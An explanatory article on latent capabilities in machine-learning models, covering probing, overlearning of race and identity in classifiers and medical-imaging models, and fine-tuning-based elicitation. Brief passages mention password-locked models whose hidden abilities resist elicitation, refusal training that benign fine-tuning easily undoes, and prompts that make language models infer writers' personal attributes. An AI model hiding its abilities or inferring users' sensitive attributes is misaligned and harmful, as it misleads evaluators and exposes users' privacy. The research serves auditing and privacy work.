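# Detecting capabilities a model was never trained to use

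## What is a latent capability?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which its developers usually choose for one job, such as telling a happy message from an angry one or matching a face to a passport photo. The model often learns more than the job requires. A system built to judge mood may also detect who is writing, and a chatbot that never discusses a subject may need only a small change to discuss it well. A "latent capability" is an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use but that someone can bring out with little effort. Because normal use does not reveal it, an evaluator has to look inside the model or change it. The tests for doing so measure different things, which people easily confuse.

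### Inside a sentiment classifier

A sentiment classifier predicts whether the mood of a short text is positive or negative. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes a classifier trained on tweets as having two parts. An encoder h turns the tweet x into a list of numbers, h(x). An output layer c, which in this paper is itself a small network, turns that list into a prediction, c(h(x)). The list h(x) is the model's *representation* of the tweet, and it is the only input to c.

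Training adjusts the numerical weights in both parts to reduce a loss, a score for how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is 0.69 when this probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. The formula has no term for anything else that h(x) might hold, so an encoder can record the writer's dialect along with the mood without raising the loss. Where dialect helps predict the mood, recording it lowers the loss.

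To find out what h(x) holds, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from the representations of a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, gives the example of a probe that predicts parts of speech from a sentiment model's representations. Privacy researchers call the probe an attacker. If it predicts the property better than chance, the property has *leaked* into the representation. Elazar and Goldberg call a property *guarded* when nobody can train such a probe. In practice, this claim has to be limited to a stated class of predictors, since a larger probe may succeed where a small one fails.

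*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to adapt the sentiment classifier from tweets to film reviews. *Elicitation* is the wider term for prompting, fine-tuning or otherwise adjusting a model to bring out the best performance it is capable of.

### Five claims that sound alike

Suppose an auditor reports that the sentiment classifier "knows" whether a writer uses African American English or Standard American English. This claim could mean any of five things, and each requires a different test.

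| Claim | What it means for the classifier | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is present in the input | The words of a tweet give away the dialect | Train a separate model to predict dialect from the raw text |
| The property is predictable from the representation | h(x) gives away the dialect | Train a probe on h(x) |
| The model uses the property | Mood predictions depend on the dialect information in h(x) | Remove that information and see whether the predictions change |
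| A small adjustment makes the model act on the property | A little further training yields a dialect detector | Fine-tune, and count the cost |
| The model acts on the property as deployed | Tweets alike in meaning get different mood labels in different dialects | Compare the outputs on matched pairs of texts |

It is easiest to show that information is present in the input. Elazar and Goldberg used tweets with dialect labels that an earlier project had inferred from the writer's location and words, and they treated dialect as a stand-in for race. A network trained directly on the text predicted the label correctly 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe on the sentiment classifier's representations was correct 64.5 percent of the time, so the encoder discards much of the dialect information but keeps enough to predict the label better than chance.

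Belinkov describes direct training of this kind as an upper bound for a probe. The best possible predictor from x would be an upper bound, because h(x) depends on x alone and cannot contain information about the writer that x lacks. Any particular network only estimates that bound, and the estimate can be too low. When Elazar and Goldberg probed DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, they reached 84.7 percent, slightly more than the network they had trained directly on 166,000 tweets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a poor probe score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it.

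These scores don't show whether the mood predictions depend on dialect. Probing measures whether information is available, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, and a model can contain information that its later layers never use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use directly. They took BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and deleted from its representations the directions that let a linear probe read a particular grammatical property. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5 percent. Deleting information about where phrases start left accuracy at 94.2 percent, even though a probe could read that information with 85 percent accuracy, against 59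 percent for always giving the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers had already used the phrase boundaries, so the result covers only the last step of the computation. An auditor could test the sentiment classifier the same way, by deleting the dialect information and counting how many mood labels change.

A model can use dialect without harming anyone. In African American English, "ain't nobody" is one negation with two markers, so a classifier that detects the dialect is more likely to read it correctly. Fairness auditors are usually concerned with unequal treatment by the deployed system, which they can check for without looking inside the model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did so with 17,479 tweets. A language model translated each tweet into Standard American English, and six other language models labelled the sentiment of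 both versions. The two labels differed for 15 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Careless translation could explain part of this, so the study also translated the Standard American English versions back and kept natural-sounding cases where both African American English versions received the same label. In 13 to 48 percent of those cases, the label still changed with the dialect.

The six were general-purpose models prompted to judge sentiment. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) tested purpose-built tools and found bias in how most of them scored African American English expressions, in most settings. One of those tools, VADER, uses a word list and hand-written rules, so it has no learned representation to probe. Such a tool can treat dialects differently because of how its list rates particular words, even though nothing inside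 it detects dialect. Unequal outputs are therefore rather weak evidence about what a model represents, though they are serious evidence about the deployed system.

The last claim, about a small adjustment, concerns what somebody could do with the classifier next. They could keep the encoder, replace the mood output with one that names the dialect, and train it on some labelled tweets. For a classifier, this is barely more than probing, because a probe attached to a frozen encoder is already a new output layer. Probing and fine-tuning differ more for abilities that take many steps. A language model's representations may distinguish correct code from faulty code even though the model cannot write correct code. A probe cannot show whether the model could quickly learn to write it, but fine-tuning tests this directly. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation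 With Password-Locked Models*, recommend fine-tuning as a more robust way to bring out what a model can do.

### Restricted models and the people who check them

A *scope-restricted model* is meant to do only one job, and developers have four main ways of making one. They can train it on a narrow task and rely on that to keep it from learning anything else. They can remove a concept, such as a *protected attribute* (race, gender or another property the system is not supposed to infer or use). They do this either by penalizing the encoder during training when a second classifier, the *adversary*, can predict the attribute, or by *concept erasure*, which alters representations after the model has computed them. They can leave a dangerous subject out of the training data. Or they can train the model to refuse certain requests.

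Removing a concept targets the model's representation, while refusal training changes deployed behaviour and may change little else. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue for distinguishing a model's abilities from its deployed behaviour. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Refusal training makes attempts rarer but, they argue, usually leaves the rate of success per attempt unchanged. They point out that it alters the weights little compared with earlier training and that even benign fine-tuning easily undoes it. Similarly, they hold that a perfect output filter would prevent the whole system from doing the harmful task, but the model inside it would still be able to.

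Which claim matters depends on the auditor. Privacy auditors care about the representation itself, because a user may give it to a company in place of the raw data. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) describes a person who shares a face image to verify their identity, and a provider who then infers their race. This goes against the principle of purpose limitation in European data protection law, which bars uses of personal data that are incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. Fairness auditors start with the deployed model's outputs. When they want to know what caused those outputs, they test whether the model uses the information in its representation.

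The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on a system's intended purpose to determine whether it is high-risk. Regulators who review only the stated purpose of a sentiment classifier, which is to judge mood, would miss that it might easily be adjusted to sort people by race.

The adjustment claim matters most to developers who release a model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model and nobody can recall it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, but would find it harder to teach the model a new one. According to Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) in *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's first release.

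### Drawing the line by cost

A latent capability is something a model does not do as deployed but that someone can get it to do with far less data or effort than teaching it from scratch would take. The definition refers to data and effort because behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a latent ability from an absent one. Donoway and colleagues point out that the two can look identical before fine-tuning and that both can improve after it. They propose measuring the difference by how many bits of information the model absorbs from its training examples.

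Some researchers instead define latent capabilities by the method needed to elicit them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (directly changing the model's internal activations as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This test is easy to apply, but it counts an ability as absent even when very little training would unlock it. *Bits That Count* reports that a single training example is sometimes enough to unlock a large part of a language model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. It would be odd to say that such models lacked the ability, and a developer who relied on that classification before a release would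 be badly misled about what the model could do.

The harder objection is that the definition may be too broad. Developers can teach almost any network almost anything with enough examples and computing power, so every network would seem to have every ability latent in it. Li and Liu (2026) address a version of this problem in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives some tiny probability to nearly every sequence of words, so the mere possibility of an output is too weak a test. They count only what a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling and training, so what counts depends on the model and the budget. Harding and Sharadin see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning a model and training a new one from its weights. They suggest the computing power fine-tuning takes as a natural proxy for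 how hard an ability is to elicit.

We can answer the objection by comparing how many examples a network needs with and without its earlier training. Let n(θ, A) be the number of labelled examples a network needs to reach accuracy A when training starts from weights θ. Dialect detection is latent in the sentiment classifier if n(θ, A) is far smaller for the classifier's weights than for the same network's random weights before any training. If the classifier needs 200 labelled tweets and the untrained network needs 20,000, the ability was latent. If the classifier needs as many examples as the untrained network to tell Welsh sentences from Breton ones, the new training taught it that ability, however well it ends up doing the task. By this test, the untrained network has no latent capabilities, because it is the baseline for the comparison.

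"Far smaller" has no exact threshold, and whether a capability counts as latent depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. Many classifiers start as a general language model, which makes most tasks in English easier to learn than they would be from random weights. Under a literal reading of the definition, all of those abilities are latent. An auditor who wants to know whether the sentiment training itself introduced the dialect capability should compare the classifier with the general model it came from. For a developer deciding on a release, the useful comparison is probably with the best model already public, because an outsider would otherwise start from that model.

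The measured amount of training needed to bring out an ability also depends on the evaluator's method. If 200 examples suffice, the ability takes little training to bring out and no later experiment will change that, but a better method may still succeed with fewer than 20,000 examples after an attempt with that many fails. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, which could be missing where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

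## What do models learn that their task never asked for?

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) introduced the term "overlearning" for when a network learns more than its task needs, and measured it on seven datasets of faces, photographs, texts and health records. Later studies of medical scans found similar leakage, but also showed that the extra information does not always come from training on the task.

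### Identity and race in a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov trained a network on each collection to do one job. They then froze it and trained a probe on the representations in the network's last hidden layer to predict a property that the job did not involve. The networks for faces were small, with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two fully connected layers, which combine the results. The probe was also a small network, trained on half as many labelled examples as the original training set held. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent. Its last two columns are for networks that the researchers had also trained to hide the property.

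| Task of the network | Property the probe predicted | Guessing | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender from a face (FaceScrub) | Which person it is | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Writer's age from a tweet | Which writer it is | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | not tested |
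| Score of a Yelp review | Which writer it is | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | not tested |
| Mortality risk from health records | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| Identity from a photo of a head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

FaceScrub contains pictures of 500 people, and a probe on the gender classifier identified the right person about a third of the time. Guessing would be right 1.4 percent of the time, and knowing the person's gender could at most double that. On UTKFace, where race and gender are almost uncorrelated, a probe on the gender classifier still predicted race far better than guessing.

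Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. Probes predicted race with 60.8 to 62.0 percent accuracy, whichever race the classifier had seen in training. The classifiers evidently learned features that distinguish races without seeing more than one. Developers could not have used the methods of the time to remove race during training, because those methods needed examples of more than one race.

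These scores have two weaknesses as evidence about narrow training. Song and Shmatikov built the scene and head-photo networks on layers already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, so the extra features may come from that earlier training. They also compared their probes only with guessing. A probe on an untrained network would have been a better control, because it would show how much information from the input a network passes along without any training.

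Song and Shmatikov's repurposing experiment has a stronger control. They replaced the upper layers of each trained network and fine-tuned it to predict the sensitive property, using 2 to 10 percent as many examples as the original training set. They also trained a new network from scratch on the same examples. With 2 percent, the repurposed tweet model was 13.0 percentage points better than the new network at identifying the writer. Depending on the number of examples, the repurposed gender classifier was 7.0 to 15.1 points better at identifying people and 0.3 to 4.7 points better at identifying race. This suggests that the gender classifier had a latent ability to recognise people. There is little sign that the mortality model had a latent ability to predict age, because on the health records the repurposed models did worse than the new networks at three of the five sample sizes, although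 Song and Shmatikov write that repurposed models always did better.

The extra features seem to appear early in training. Song and Shmatikov measured how similarly a network trained on gender and one trained on race or identity represented the same inputs. The networks' lower layers became similar very early, although the tasks were unrelated. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers were similar.

### What hiding the attribute cost

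Song and Shmatikov tried two ways of censoring an attribute, which means training the network to hide it. One used adversarial training, and the other added a penalty for how much the representation reveals about the attribute and about the input as a whole.

The loss of accuracy on the main task varied widely. Adversarial training cut the tweet model's accuracy on age from 76.2 to 58.0 percent and barely hid the writer's identity. In the head-photo network, it hid the property almost completely, but accuracy on the main task fell from 77.3 to 52.0 percent. The information penalty worked much better on scenes, cutting the probe's accuracy on scene type from 31.0 to 2.3 percent while accuracy on indoor versus outdoor fell only from 91.4 to 89.8 percent. Knowing the correct indoor or outdoor label could by itself double the accuracy of random guessing to 2.7 percent, so the probe did no better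 than that label alone might allow.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censored models either fail at their task or still leak. The scene result does not fit that conclusion well.

They did show that a low probe score can be misleading. They trained a separate network to predict the attribute from raw inputs, then trained a small layer to translate censored representations into those of the separate network. For the adversarially trained gender classifier, a probe on the translated representations identified the right person about 40 percent of the time, up from 30.2 percent. That is higher than the original probe's accuracy on the uncensored classifier, so the original probe had been too weak to find everything. Translation helped much less against the information penalty, where accuracy on scene type rose only to 3.1 percent.

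The choice of layer also matters, because someone repurposing a model can start from any of them. When Song and Shmatikov censored only the fully connected layers of the FaceScrub classifier, gender accuracy fell by less than one point, but models repurposed from its last convolutional layer still beat new networks by 4.8 to 7.4 points at identifying people. Censoring that convolutional layer at the lowest strength lowered gender accuracy by 0.6 points and cut the advantage to at most 1.5 points. At the highest strength, censoring any convolutional layer lowered gender accuracy by 20 to 45 points. This classifier could therefore be restricted with little loss of accuracy, but only by censoring the right layer at the right strength.

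### Race in medical scans

A probe can detect a property either because the network learned the property during training or because the network preserved information already in the input. Research on medical scans has examined this distinction most closely.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks directly to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they themselves cannot identify a patient's race from scans.

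The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to predict race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images. The networks could still predict race after filtering removed all the anatomy a person could recognize, and in most cases they did nearly as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Some signal remained at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels.

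All of this is evidence about the *images*, not about what a network trained to find disease will represent.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new output layer to predict race from its representations. They ran the same test on three controls: a disease model trained only on White patients, a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, and a network with random weights. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the others in CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays.

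| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on medical scans, yet race could be predicted from its representations about as well as from those of the disease models. Even a network with random weights preserved much of the signal. So the disease model's representations contain information about race, but there is no sign that learning about disease put it there. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network on disease, sex and race together, its AUC for race was on average about 0.17 higher than the ordinary disease model's, which means the ordinary model's representations missed much of the available signal.

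These controls also change how we should interpret the single-race gender classifiers. If general visual features are enough to separate races in X-rays, they may also be enough in photographs of faces, and the gender task may have contributed little to that ability.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that the disease model used race. They plotted the main directions of variation in its representations and found no visible grouping by race or sex, though younger patients lay closer to the "no finding" label. Statistical tests suggested some association between race and the outputs for particular conditions, and the model was worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that plots can miss weak effects.

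### Where the signal may come from

Hospitals scan patients in different ways, and a network could pick up those differences instead of anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter which found that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute heavily to race detection. They also cite work by Burns and colleagues, who identified race using only counts of pixels at each brightness level, which contain no information about shape.

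Experts have struggled to identify the signal more precisely. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel considered why a classifier was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the collarbone appeared higher in the image. The panel suspected portable bedside scans, which tend to show a higher collarbone, but such scans should have made that prediction more likely.

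The evidence that models predict race from indirect clues is stronger for heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but race prediction was less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably predicting race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. For chest X-rays and mammograms, however, Gichoya and colleagues found that race prediction held up even for models trained on images from a single machine type or a single hospital. The source of the signal may well differ between kinds of scan.

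If part of the signal comes from how hospitals take and select images, careful data preparation should reduce leakage, and some evidence suggests that it does. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease model on frontal X-rays only, with one image per patient and randomly altered copies. They tested it on equal numbers of cases of each disease from four racial groups. When they froze the model and trained a new output layer to predict race, it reached an AUC of only 0.64. Glocker and colleagues found 0.78 to 0.80, but the datasets and test sets differ too much to attribute the gap to preparation alone.

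Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference on scans from the same source. On scans from another hospital system, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and left diagnosis almost as accurate as before. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.57, but it also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, though the gain is small.

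### Larger medical models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear probes on three frozen image encoders, using X-rays from 15,000 patients.

| Encoder | Training data | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
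| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The general encoder revealed more demographic information than the biomedical one and nearly as much about race as the radiology one, which had an advantage because its training data included CheXpert. This agrees with the ImageNet result of Glocker and colleagues. It also weakens reports that don't include a general encoder as a control. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), for instance, presents probe results as confirmation that a chest X-ray model encodes demographic information. The probes predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. The model does encode this information, but a network never trained on X-rays might have scored about the same.

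Askari and Golnari also provide some evidence that disease classifiers use demographic information. They removed the demographic information that a linear model could extract from the representations, then retrained the classifiers. Before removal, the classifiers using BiomedCLIP wrongly labeled sick patients healthy more often among patients under 40 than among those in the largest age group. Removal cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed, but the change was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The classifiers therefore probably relied on age, but it remains unclear whether they used race.

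In the largest study, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. They ran each slide through a frozen pathology foundation model and trained another network to predict sex, age group and race from its representations. Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The average for sex excludes organs such as the prostate and ovary. Results varied widely between organs, and the AUC for race was 0.79 in skin but only 0.53 in the pancreas.

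Differences in disease explained little of this. Balancing the demographic groups in training lowered the average AUCs by at most 0.018, and testing only within groups of similar diagnoses lowered them by at most 0.022. Chen and colleagues suggest that the race signal in skin may come partly from pigment and from differences in which patients have biopsies and where on the body. They tested only one encoder, so their results cannot show whether training on pathology slides made the information easier to read.

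### Language models that guess who is writing

A user can test whether a language model can infer personal attributes by asking it, without training a probe. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, which builds on work by Staab and colleagues. An attacker gathers texts by one person, puts them in a prompt that asks for the writer's age, location or gender, and counts how many answers are correct. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), security researchers have shown that language models can infer sensitive attributes from users' text and images, and that this leakage can build up over repeated interactions.

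A model's correct guess about a writer's age or region is stronger evidence of ability than a probe score, because the model itself produces the guess. It does not show that the model makes such guesses unprompted. Training may have encouraged this ability. A language model learns to predict the next word, and people of different ages and regions choose different words, so working out who is writing helps with the task. The ability does go beyond the purpose of the deployed product, such as answering customers' questions.

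*InferPriv* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers a less direct risk. An AI agent carries out a routine task for a user, and the person who receives its reply tries to infer the user's sensitive attributes from indirect cues. The benchmark scores this separately from open disclosure and task success. For example, an agent that never mentions its user's illness could still reveal it by asking for appointments near a particular clinic. Because the recipient makes the inference, a poor score shows that the agent failed to hide the attribute, not that the agent inferred it.

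### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model that predicts well has not necessarily learned a great deal about its subject. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures the share of variation that predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.) Under Newton's laws, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how they will move. Vafa and colleagues call these facts the *state* and asked whether the model had learned to rely on it.

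Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works by fine-tuning, unlike the probes discussed so far. The idea is that a learner with little data has to fall back on its own assumptions, so the way it generalises shows what those assumptions are. The test is easiest to follow for the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
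2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of game transcripts with the labels of their final boards.
3. Collect its predictions for new transcripts, and repeat with many random labellings.

If a fine-tuned model relies on the board, it makes the same prediction for any two transcripts that lead to the same board, because those transcripts must have the same label. Vafa and colleagues call this respecting state. When the boards differ, the predictions should often differ too, which they call distinguishing state. They score each property on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

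After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the games had not made the model rely more on the board, even though around 90 percent or more of its top moves were legal. The same training made the other four types of network better at respecting state, but it made all five worse at distinguishing it.

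Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The models tend to treat different boards alike when the same moves are legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still had the right set of legal moves. The model had learned only as much about the board as its task required, which is roughly the opposite of overlearning.

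The orbit model did poorly on a version of the test for continuous quantities. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor, and a search for the formula that best described them gave a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the best fit was a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true state.

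In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's design caused this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. They then trained their own transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates. When a model was given only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the force from its representations with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but probes could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly.

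The models with a long view had learned something general about orbits, but not Newton's version of it. There was little reason for them to learn it, since they already predicted more accurately than the models with a short view. But Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes, which can show that a force is readable from a model but not that the model can use it. They also did not test whether their models would learn new physics tasks faster, so their work does not overturn the main finding of Vafa and colleagues that accurate prediction in one task is weak evidence that a model will do well at a related one.

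The results on race and gravity are compatible because the two abilities require different amounts of computation. The signal for race is spread across the whole image, and even random layers preserve part of it. But force must be calculated from several quantities, and a network will probably do that only if doing so helps with its task. An evaluator should expect narrow models to retain information that is plainly in their inputs, but be much more hesitant to credit them with abilities that require further computation.

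### When unrequested features arise

**Shared low-level features** are the best-supported explanation. Song and Shmatikov found that networks for unrelated tasks develop similar lower layers, and the tests on ImageNet and DINOv2 show that features learned from everyday pictures can reveal a patient's race. In the censoring experiments, removing identity from the first two convolutional layers of the gender classifier lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points even at the lowest strength, as one would expect if both tasks use the same features. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues proved that any useful representation must leak some information, but their proof doesn't show which attributes will leak.

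An attribute need not correlate with the task for a model to learn it, as the weak link between race and gender in UTKFace shows. Correlation may still determine whether the model uses the attribute. Age correlates strongly with disease, and the evidence that X-ray models use an attribute is clearest for age. In some settings, correlations between race and how hospitals take scans explain part of the race signal, but researchers have not settled how much.

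The role of **model size** is mostly conjecture. The face classifiers of Song and Shmatikov were tiny by current standards but still leaked information their task didn't call for, so leakage doesn't require a large model. The three encoders that Askari and Golnari compared differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Liu and colleagues varied one aspect of size directly. In their toy model of a swinging object, using more numbers to represent each position helped the model learn which positions were neighbours, but only up to about eight numbers.

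Song and Shmatikov conjecture that more varied training data forces a network to learn more general features, and they have some indirect evidence. They trained one gender classifier on 50 people and another on 500, with the same number of pictures, and the second's representations moved further from their random starting point. This measures how much the network changed, but they did not report whether the second classifier leaked more information. The amount of data has a clearer effect in the toy model, where more training examples steadily improved the map of positions until the gains levelled off. Variety in the attribute itself seems to matter least, since classifiers trained on only one race revealed race about as well as those trained on all of them.

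## What does a successful probe show?

Most of the evidence in the previous section came from probes. A good probe score shows that the probe can predict a property from a representation. But a probe can score well for several reasons, some of which have little to do with what the model learned.

### How probing works

A researcher who wants to know whether a sentiment classifier represents dialect would take these steps:

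1. Freeze the classifier, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. Run labelled tweets through it and save each tweet's representation at one layer, together with its dialect label.
3. Train a probe on most of these pairs.
4. Test the probe on the remaining pairs, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the more common label.
5. Repeat for each layer.

Several groups proposed this method in 2016. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied linear probes to image classifiers. For a representation hₖ at layer k, a linear probe computes softmax(Whₖ + b). It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation for each class, using different weights for each, and turns the sums into probabilities. It cannot combine the numbers in any more complicated way.

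In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell with nearly every block of layers, from 94 percent after the first to 31 percent after the sixteenth. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed in many locations to take readings at the same time.

### Why a strong probe may do the work itself

The falling error rates look as if the later layers contained more information about the picture, but this is impossible. Write X for the input, h(X) for its representation and Z for the property of interest. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. According to the data-processing inequality,

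I(Z; h(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

Computation can lose information about Z but never add any. Later layers make the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who had to recognize the lion quickly could only use the photograph.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) takes the argument further. If a language model never gives two sentences exactly the same representation, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its representation. The representation then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

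A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover the input and use it to solve the task. Its score would show that the task is solvable, but we would learn nothing about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

### Testing the probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang measure the probe's own contribution with a *control task*. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probed it for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar connects words to these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

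selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost anything. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity.

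Suppose an auditor has 10,000 tweets by 500 writers, and trains a linear probe and a large one to predict dialect from the sentiment classifier's representations. Both correctly label 80 percent of held-out tweets by the same writers. She then tosses a coin for each writer, gives all of that writer's tweets the resulting label, and trains both probes again. The linear probe scores 55 percent on the coin-toss labels and the large one scores 78 percent. Selectivity is therefore 80 − 55 = 25 points for the linear probe and 80 − 78 = 2 points for the large one. The large probe may have reached 80 percent on dialect by recognising the writers and remembering which dialect each of them uses, so its score is poor evidence that the representation encodes dialect itself. The linear probe is much less able to do this, so it has more likely found something that tweets in the same dialect share. The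 auditor could check by testing both probes on tweets by new writers.

Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 versus 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

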